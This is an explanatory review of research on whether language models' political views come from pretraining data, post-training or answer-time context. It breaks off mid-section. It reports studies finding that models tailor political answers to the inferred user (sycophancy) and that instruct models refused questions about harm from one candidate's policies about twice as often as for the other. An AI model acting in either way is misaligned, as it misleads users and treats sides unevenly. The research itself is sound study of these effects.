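# Whether political and cultural views in language models are fixed in pretraining or shaped at answer time

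## What a model's political view is and when it could be formed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models, and hundreds of millions of people ask them questions, including political ones. Since 2023, researchers have given these models political questionnaires in a series of studies, most of which found answers somewhat left of centre. Researchers disagree about why. Some point to the enormous body of text that a model is first trained on, some to the later training that turns it into an assistant, and some to the wording and setting of the question.

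### One question put to different models

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the unfinished sentence "Abortion access in America should be..." to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024. The base model has gone through only the first stage of training and continues whatever text it receives. It wrote "a right, not a privilege" and added that 87 per cent of US counties have no abortion provider. The instruct model, which Meta had trained further to answer requests, wrote "a complex and sensitive topic" and began a list of arguments for and against.

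The same base model also completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, in the voice of a Republican opponent, so this evidence isn't enough to call it progressive. Across Tam's 84 prompts, the base model's partisan voice changed from prompt to prompt, while the instruct model gave balanced text on every political prompt. The change was milder in other model families, where most of the instruct models' answers were still not neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark that draws on politicians' social media posts, found that neutral answers rose from 3.1 per cent in the base version to 22.1 per cent in the instruct version of Google's Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent in Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen.

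A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Tam tested no reasoning models, but *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) prints the opening of one such chain, from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on whether abortion should be permitted. The model was prompted to give the answer of an imagined survey respondent, a Hispanic man of 45 to 60 who is a moderate Democrat and has no degree or religion. The chain starts from these traits to work out what he would reply. Because this is role-play, it is not directly comparable to Tam's outputs. *PoliticsBench* (2026) comes closer to ordinary deliberation. It has models play through political scenarios and splits each turn into a thinking part and a response part. For most models, the thinking part contained arguments for both sides and then a compromise. For Grok, and sometimes Gemini, it did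 not.

### The stages at which a view could form

Most companies disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mainly from web pages and academic papers. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make the actual next token more probable. Midtraining followed, using another 100 billion tokens selected to favour code, mathematics and general knowledge. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this selection. A modern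 base model has therefore already been trained on some assistant-style text, which makes it harder to treat as a record of what the raw web contains.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with a question about Germany, whereas a fine-tuned model answers "Paris", a fact it had already learned in pretraining. Developers need few examples for this, about 13,000 in one well-known case and 1,000 in another. The model learns positions from these examples as well as a style of answering. If most of the example answers about immigration are hedged, the model learns to hedge about immigration.

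Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. In the classic method, the model writes between four and nine answers to each prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted score, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs less computation and no reward model. It uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with an earlier copy of the model as the baseline. Political judgement enters through the rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and as Timoneda points out, the raters who apply such rules add their own judgements about what makes a good political answer.

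Training to reason is newer. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, learned first from long worked examples, then from preferences, and then from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results that a program can often check, such as a correct sum or working code. This last step also included general chat, but little of the material is political. Any effect on political views would therefore have to be mostly indirect, through the model learning to work through considerations before answering.

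Olmo 3 has a reasoning version, Think, and a quick-answer version, Instruct. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), fine-tuning for Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. A difference between the two finished models therefore mixes the effects of written reasoning and different training. The same study isolates the effect of written reasoning by running the Think models with an empty reasoning block, which removes the reasoning without changing the weights.

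At answer time the weights are fixed, but the answer can still vary with the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), the user's question, the earlier conversation, the amount of randomness in word choice, and any reasoning the model has just written, since each new token depends on all the text before it. Companies may also add filters that block a request or alter a reply. Timoneda notes that an outsider usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a political answer, and this is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

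### Stance, view and bias

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions that call for a judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") from questions of fact ("What is the current immigration rate?"). They define a stance as the position a model takes on one question of judgement (support, neutral or oppose). To get the model's value on a whole topic, they average the probability of each stance over many questions.

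Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, build consistency into the definition, so that a single answer does not amount to a stance. They write each statement in six versions, including a negated and an inverted one, combine these with 12 forms of instruction and sample 30 replies to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The score is

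stance on policy p = average over statements j of (a<sub>j</sub> × r<sub>j</sub>)

where r<sub>j</sub> is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and a<sub>j</sub> is positive if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and negative if it opposes it. Agreement with free childcare, for instance, counts towards an expanded welfare state. A score near 1 or −1 means steady support or opposition. A score near 0 means that the model swings between the two, which is different from the explicit "neutral" that Bhatia and colleagues record as an answer of its own.

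Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because readers tend to take it to mean something that needs correcting. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, have a more basic objection. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would be the gap between a model and neutrality, which nobody has defined well. The researchers instead measure ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes. In the rest of this discussion, "view" means such a pattern and doesn't imply that a model believes anything. A model's distance from a specific benchmark can still be measured without defining neutrality. Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, report how far models' answers are from those of the median American voter.

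### The main instruments

Forced-choice tests require the model to pick a listed option. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a 2001 online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers are converted into two scores, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warn that a score near the centre can come from random answers as well as moderate ones.

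Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with real voters using 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, which surveys 60,000 Americans. They instructed the models to reply as a US voter with one word, "support" or "oppose". They then placed models and voters on a single scale from Democratic to Republican, though that scale accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Voting-advice statements come from websites that match voters with parties before an election. Ceron and colleagues use 239 of them from seven European countries. The statements are more concrete than the Compass propositions but still leave out the trade-offs of a real decision. Barmettler, in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), gave nine models both a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the official booklets for real referenda, which include the arguments of both sides. The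 models' answers leaned left on the questionnaire but were moderate on the referenda.

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family and morals, including whether abortion is ever justifiable. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers with the spread of answers in each country. This shows how similar the model's answers are to those of, say, Dutch or Vietnamese respondents, without using a single answer to represent a whole population.

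In open-ended tests, the model writes freely and a person or another model scores the text. Bhatia and colleagues put together 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. They sampled five replies to each question and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each reply. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. Tam argues that the test format matters a great deal, because a forced-choice test doesn't let the model reply that there are arguments on both sides.

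Paired prompts keep the issue the same but change the political side. Anthropic asks for opposing positions in matched prompts and checks whether the model treats them even-handedly, while OpenAI writes five versions of each of about 500 prompts, varying the slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) replaces one side's term with the other's and finds that this alone shifts the stance models express.

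### What "fixed in pretraining" can mean

People who say a model's views are fixed in pretraining may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs widely.

The mildest claim is that pretraining determines which side a model takes, even if later training makes the stance stronger or weaker. Ceron and colleagues support this claim for Olmo 3, whose versions all leaned the same way on the policy issues they tested, from the base model onwards. They note that the match they found between training text and answers is a correlation and does not show cause.

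The much stronger claim that later training cannot change the view is false as a general rule. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 per cent. Among the replies that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0.00 in one copy to 0.99 in another. The experiment does not rule out narrower versions of the claim, because the test questions were rewordings of the training questions, and in the wider set of experiments the effect was smaller on questions outside the training material. It also shows what post-training can do when it is designed to change political answers, not what ordinary post-training does.

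Some prompts can change the view, contrary to the remaining claim. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that system prompts telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most models. Adding a few politically slanted questions and answers to the user's prompt had a much larger effect, especially on economic questions and in larger, newer models.

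When a model learned a view does not determine how easily a prompt can change it. A model can lean towards the welfare state from pretraining onwards and still reverse its position after four slanted examples. A stance that stays the same under one kind of prompt may also have been learned late. Timoneda found that Gemma declined to take a side on abortion whatever the user's politics, but neutral answers are rare in Gemma's base version, so its reticence probably comes more from post-training than from pretraining.

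### The three positions and their predictions

According to the pretraining position, a model's political direction comes from its pretraining text, and later stages mostly adjust how strongly and politely it expresses that direction. Ceron and colleagues provide the main evidence for this position.

On the post-training view, the example answers and preference rankings create all or most of the recognisable slant. Aldahoul and colleagues argue for this view after finding that instruct models were well to the left of their base versions.

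According to the answer-time position, a model has different tendencies in different contexts rather than a single view that exists before the question is asked. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute part of the measured slant to sycophancy, the habit of adapting answers to whoever seems to be asking, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). Timoneda reports their finding that models become less liberal when the prompt identifies the user as conservative.

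| Position | Base models | Changed prompts | Added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lean the same way as their instruct versions, though perhaps weakly | Alter the strength of a stance more often than its side | Rarely changes the side |
| Post-training | Show little steady slant; copies of one base model diverge after different post-training | Move answers within the habits that post-training taught, including hedging | Follows the trained stance, unless training to reason has itself changed it |
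| Answer time | Take whichever side the opening words suggest | Shift stances and sometimes reverse them, in instruct models too | Can change the answer, because the reasoning becomes part of the context |

The positions overlap more than the table shows. Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, attribute the slant to post-training but also describe a model as a "family of conditional response distributions", which is close to the answer-time view. The prediction about base models is the hardest to test because base models follow instructions badly. A score near zero may mean that pretraining left no slant, or only that the model failed to answer the question.

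## The case that views come from pretraining data

During pretraining, a model learns from trillions of tokens which words tend to follow which, and in doing so it also learns which opinions tend to accompany which topics. If most web pages about climate policy support it, the model becomes more likely to produce text that supports it too. The training that follows is much shorter and starts from a model that already has this tendency.

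Developers have attributed the political lean of their own models to training data. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that the leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that this was "due to the types of training data available on the internet" (quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*). This explanation is convenient for a developer because it places the cause outside the company. Meta did not treat the lean as permanent. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that the company claimed progress with the new model, and that experts find the matter more complex but also trace much of the bias to training data.

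Researchers often assume that models' political views come from their training data. *Large Means Left* (2025), for example, found a left-leaning bias in a range of models and named training data as the likely source, but did not examine any. A proper test has to use the few models whose developers publish their training data.

### The political make-up of training text

Ceron and colleagues sampled about 1.4 million documents from the training sets of three model families: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI). They chose these families because their training sets do not overlap. Many open models are trained on the same web collections, so a lean they share could come from a single source. The team excluded code, mathematics and non-English texts.

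Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The neutral category includes both centrist and non-political texts, though a check of topics suggested that most were non-political.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
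| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning set | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO set | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is a small part of every set, on average 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of the post-training ones. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents cover partly different topics. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing came up mainly in left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws came up mainly in right-leaning ones. The data for the older Olmo 2 leans left even more strongly, with about 2.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in pretraining and nearly 12 in the fine-tuning set.

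The much steeper ratios in post-training seem to count against the pretraining position. Its defenders can reply that Dolma 3 takes up 4.05 terabytes and the fine-tuning set 3 gigabytes, so nearly all the political text Olmo 3 processes comes from pretraining. Some of the post-training lean may also reflect an assistant's way of speaking more than views on policy. One frequent topic among the political documents in the fine-tuning set has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect" among its key words, which suggests cautious replies to users at least as much as arguments about government.

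### Matching the text to the answers

A count of left and right documents doesn't show what the text supports on a given issue. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, label whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of the data is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The stance is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217), or about 0.59. The rest of the column comes from the same calculation on the published counts for the other seven policies.

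| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance of RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
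| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The text favours all four policies the researchers class as left-wing and opposes all four they class as right-wing. All the other pretraining and post-training datasets they examined lean the same way on each issue.

The models' own stances come from their answers to the voting-advice statements. The researchers compared the two sets of eight scores using Pearson's r, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. For the Olmo 3 base model, r was 0.92 with the pretraining text and 0.91 with the midtraining text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated with the fine-tuning set at 0.96, and after preference optimisation they correlated with the DPO set at 0.93. Falcon 2's stances correlated with RefinedWeb at 0.88, and Pythia's correlated with the Pile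 at only 0.66.

Most of the datasets had their weakest stance on law and order, and most of the models had hardly any stance on it either. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and answers already exists by the end of pretraining, and that post-training mostly strengthens it. Fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance than pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and DPO data did on three.

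### How much eight issues can show

With only eight points, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the Olmo 3 base model and its midtraining text runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and the one for the fine-tuned model runs from 0.80 to 0.99. These overlap so much that the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 may be due to chance. Pythia's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, which probably explains the poor result, but one of the three model families still provides no real support.

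A high correlation shows that the text and the model lean the same way on the same issues, but it is weak evidence that the model absorbed the balance of opinion on each one. A model that gave the left-wing answer on all eight issues with equal firmness would have scores that correlate with the RefinedWeb column above at 0.91, slightly higher than the real Falcon 2's, despite having learned nothing about how the issues differ. The correlation also ignores the overall size of the scores, so it can be high for a base model whose answers are close to neutral.

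The figures also cannot link a model to its own corpus in particular. The four pretraining and midtraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match Pythia's training text about as well as its own. This similarity suggests that different ways of filtering the English web do not change its political direction. A sharper test would need a corpus that leans the other way, and none of the six does.

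The labels are another possible source of error. Language models assigned the labels for left, right, support and opposition. These models learned from web text similar to that used to train the models under study, and any lean the two groups share could distort the comparison. The instructions for the left-right sorting gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as the right-leaning equivalent, although "estate tax" is the legal name of the American tax. The instructions also defined left and right by the two American parties, whereas the statements put to the models come from Europe.

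The team checked the classifier's labels against those of human annotators. On news articles, the annotators agreed with 83 per cent of its left-leaning labels. The classifier found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles but 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Policy stances were harder to label, even for people. Two annotators who read 200 documents agreed well on environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on spending cuts (0.48).

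A second check did not use language models. Where a document's web address was available, the researchers counted how many documents came from left-leaning and right-leaning American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 per cent of the matched documents in Dolmino 3, 85 per cent in Dolma 3 and 86 per cent in RefinedWeb. These figures are weaker independent confirmation than they seem, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list count as left-leaning. A corpus that drew equally on every outlet would already get 79 per cent of its matched documents from left-leaning ones.

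The evidence comparing successive training stages comes only from Olmo models, because only they have public data for every stage. Even their base model was not trained on web text alone, since midtraining included assistant-style text. Ceron and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlations do not show causation.

### Supreme Court cases and occupations

Xu, Santosh and colleagues had earlier compared models with their training text on much more specific questions in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025). They used 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, political scientists had surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans. One case was about whether states may ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, as did 77 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats.

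Eight models answered each question 30 times. To measure the views in training text, the team searched five public corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The answers of two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with the views in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, both highly significant. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with the views of the surveyed public.

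This is a useful second source of support because it covers 32 questions instead of eight policy areas. It also weakens the rival explanation that models simply reflect average American opinion. However, the contrast doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training data and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

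Only the Olmo models were known to have trained on the corpus they were compared with. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, so the correlations are not specific to a model's known training data. The eight-issue study has the same problem. The multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the English corpora, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because it also trained on text in other languages. The answer options may also confuse law with opinion. "States cannot prohibit in-person religious gatherings" is a position, but after the ruling it also describes the law, which a model could have learned as a fact.

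All eight models had been through post-training, so the study can't directly separate its effects from those of pretraining. The team looked for a correlation between the Olmo models' answers and their post-training data and found none. But only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning set, and only 10 had any in the preference data. With so little material, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that post-training made no difference.

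The effects of pretraining and post-training are easier to tell apart for gender stereotypes. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted how often Dolma links each of 220 occupations with male or female words. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The Olmo base model followed these proportions closely but slightly exaggerated the shortage of women, while the instruct versions reduced it. The base and instruct versions received different prompts, however, so part of the reduction may come from the wording. If politics worked the same way, pretraining would set the starting point and post-training could push against it. In the political data for Olmo 3, though, the fine-tuning text leans the same way as the web text, and more strongly.

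### Experiments that change the text

Researchers could test directly whether pretraining data causes a model's views by training the same model from scratch several times, each time on a different mix of political text, and comparing the results. This is too expensive for large models, so they have instead used continued pretraining, in which they take a finished model and resume next-word training on new text.

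In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on six separate bodies of text. Both models are tiny by current standards. The texts were left-wing, centrist and right-wing collections from news and from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers then gave each copy the Political Compass Test and found that models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text.

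Most shifts were small. On scales from −10 to 10, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on social questions and 0.90 on economic ones, and news text moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. The main exception was left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

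The direction of the shifts supports the pretraining position by showing that political text changes political answers. Their small size also fits that position, since it may mean that the original pretraining is hard to overwrite. Feng and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also allow that the added text and training time may have been too small. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary the original pretraining. It did not test post-training either, although Xu and colleagues cite it for the claim that post-training shifts opinions relatively little.

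The same paper reports that, of the 14 models the team tested without further training, the older BERT family gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT family. Books made up a large part of early training data and web pages dominate later sets, and the researchers suggest, more speculatively, that models absorbed the web's more liberal tone. They note that some of the newer models had also learned from human feedback, which could account for part of the gap.

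*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides newer causal evidence about a different kind of political slant. It examines news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. In a large public training set, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, in some cases almost a quarter. Several commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material, so their training data probably contained it.

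Additional pretraining on state-scripted news made an open model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable to the government. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect, even news from state-controlled outlets about similar events, so more Chinese text alone does not explain the change. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, and the model with the added scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The difference was present even though each version went through ordinary post-training in English before the test.

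This supports the pretraining position more strongly than a correlation would, because the researchers changed the text and the side the model took changed with it. But it does not show that the left lean of English-language answers has the same cause. Chinese state news repeats set phrases on a narrow range of subjects, whereas the left-leaning part of the English web is a loose majority among many voices. The open model had also been trained on little Chinese before, so its answers may have been easier to change than those of a model trained on plenty of text on the subject. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

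For commercial models, researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants judge which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. A wider comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

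That last pattern is again a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their studies, taken alone, could have another explanation. But they think state influence on training data best explains all of them together. If they are right, pretraining can give a model different slants in different languages. A commercial model uses the same weights whichever language the user writes in, but a question in Chinese draws more heavily on what the model learned from Chinese text, which changes the answer.

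## The case that post-training produces the views

If a model got its political lean from web text, its base version should already lean the same way as its instruct version. Several groups of researchers have tested this by asking both versions the same questions. Most found base models near the political centre and instruct models clearly to the left of it, which suggests that the lean comes from post-training.

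### Models on the same scale as politicians and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view. They first placed 43 finished models on the scales that political scientists use for people. The models responded as if they were House members voting on 1,221 bills, justices ruling on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and voters answering the 46 voter-survey questions. In each exercise, a statistical method placed models and people on the same scale, with those who gave similar answers close together.

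The results depend on the comparison group. Compared with legislators, most models fell between the two parties on the main left-right dimension but were liberal on a second dimension, covering civil rights. Every model on the published chart was to the left of Justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, both moderate conservatives. Every model was also on the Democratic side of the voter scale, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about 4.2. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the least liberal models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

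The models' positions varied widely by issue, which these overall scores don't show. About half of their positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties. Mistral Large was liberal on abortion and immigration but strongly conservative on policing.

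The role a model plays also affects its answers. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted as a legislator and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter, and Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives each model a single ideology. Small changes to the voter prompt had less effect. Among the 33 models that took a position on at least half the questions under every wording, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 (kappa), even when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter. Several other models stopped taking positions when asked to answer "as an LLM".

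### The same models before and after post-training

To find out where the lean comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the 2022 and 2024 survey questions to the base and instruct versions of three models. They asked each version every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and kept its most common answer.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
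|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

The base models mostly scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, and all three instruct versions ended up close to the average strong Democrat. The exception was the Llama base model, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. According to the heading of the paper's chart, the partisan lean comes from instruction tuning, "not pretraining". The claim in the text is weaker, that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the lean. Only amplification fits Llama's 2022 result, because the base model was already more than halfway from zero to its final position before post-training began.

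A base model that doesn't understand the task will also score near the centre, so the researchers checked whether each model gave the same answers when the order of the options was reversed. They left out a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model chose whichever option came first on every question. The other three base models gave the same answer to more than 85 per cent of the questions, which makes guessing by position unlikely. The check does not rule out a habit of answering "support" to almost everything, because reversing the options would not change those answers. On a survey that mixes left-wing and right-wing proposals, that habit would also produce a score near the centre.

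The team also reports that post-training made the models more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then took the variance of each model's answers. The base models' answers were at least as mixed as those of the median voter, whose variance is about 0.79. The instruct versions fell to about the level of strong partisans, who average 0.61. With this coding, however, the variance depends only on the average answer:

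variance = 1 − (average answer)²

A model that gives 23 liberal and 23 conservative answers has a variance of 1, while one that gives 37 liberal and 9 conservative answers has a variance of 0.63. Any model that moves from the centre to one side therefore becomes more "consistent" by this measure, so the increase in consistency adds little to the finding that the models moved left.

### Earlier comparisons

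A better test of consistency is whether a model keeps its position when the wording changes. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) wrote three versions of each of 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, one with the political meaning reversed, and combined these with ten ways of asking for a response. Eleven models produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text, and a trained classifier sorted them into agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

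The base models' overall scores were all around zero, while the instruct versions of all three open families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) scored further left. But the base models' scores were averages of very different results. The base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond" to the statement. Its chat version scored left-wing with the "please respond" wording. Post-training moved the model left and made its position steadier, and this time the steadiness isn't a by-product of the scoring.

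The lean was modest. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme, and GPT-4 was near the centre. Faulborn and colleagues warn that prompting base models may not be the best way to measure them. They discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier was not confident enough, and kept relatively few from the base models.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, had run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Around the start of 2024, he gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each. Ten of the questionnaires placed most of the models left of centre, and the other, the Nolan Test, classified most as centrists. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series scored close to the centre on the same questionnaires, almost indistinguishable from a fake respondent that picked answers at random.

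Rozado called the base-model results "inconclusive" and did not treat them as proof that pretraining is neutral. On average, 42 per cent of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11 per cent for the chat models. Even when his automatic classifier assigned a reply to one of the options, it matched his own reading in only 56 per cent of a sample of base-model replies, compared with 93 per cent of a sample from chat models. He also suggested that pretraining might create a left-wing tendency that becomes visible only once a model can answer questions, in which case even politically neutral fine-tuning would appear to move the model left. Later comparisons still have to account for this possibility.

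In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found signs that post-training can strengthen a model's political preference. They held a mock presidential election in which each model chose 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Of 18 instruct models, 16 chose Biden every time. Among three base models, Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden 100 times, Llama-3-70B 85 times and Mixtral 47 times. The instruct versions of all three chose him every time. The Llama base model chose Trump only when his name came first.

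The team then asked about the effects of each candidate's policies on 45 topics and scored the tone of the replies with a standard word list. The base models were already more positive about Biden, and post-training widened the gap from 0.127 to 0.184 on neutral questions and from 0.012 to 0.117 on questions about negative effects. Because the models answered in free text, these results don't depend on whether base models can handle multiple choice.

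The 18 instruct models also refused selectively, declining 35.6 per cent of the questions about harm from Biden's policies and 16.9 per cent of those about harm from Trump's. A questionnaire that forces an answer cannot detect this kind of slant.

### Further left and more neutral

A model can learn both to answer neutrally when that is allowed and to choose the liberal option when it must pick a side. The rise in neutral answers that *Whose Side Are You On?* found after post-training can therefore coexist with a shift to the left. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the answer options. The voter survey had no neutral option, whereas the benchmark of politicians' posts allowed "neutral" and "not sure", and instruct models chose those answers more often than base models did.

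The benchmark contains 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. For each post, the model identified the politician's position, then answered five differently worded questions about its own stance. The comparison of base and instruct versions measured how often models were neutral and how well their five answers agreed, but not which side they took, so it can't confirm or refute the shift to the left.

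Agreement between the answers rose from 56.9 to 61.7 per cent in Llama, fell from 60.8 to 49.5 per cent in Gemma, and fell slightly in Qwen. When the researchers removed the neutral and unsure answers, agreement rose in Llama and Qwen and hardly changed in Gemma. Much of the apparent inconsistency in the instruct models therefore came from switching between a position and neutrality, and less from switching sides. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may explain the extra neutral answers, but they did not examine the training data. Tam thinks such neutrality is superficial and leaves the base model's partisan structure intact.

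### Which step of post-training moves the answers

These comparisons cover only the model before the first step of post-training and after the last, so they can't separate the effects of each step. Bhatia and colleagues did the post-training themselves, starting from four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with between 3 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets, saved copies at regular intervals, and put their 550 questions to every copy.

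They describe a change in stance with two numbers:

drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

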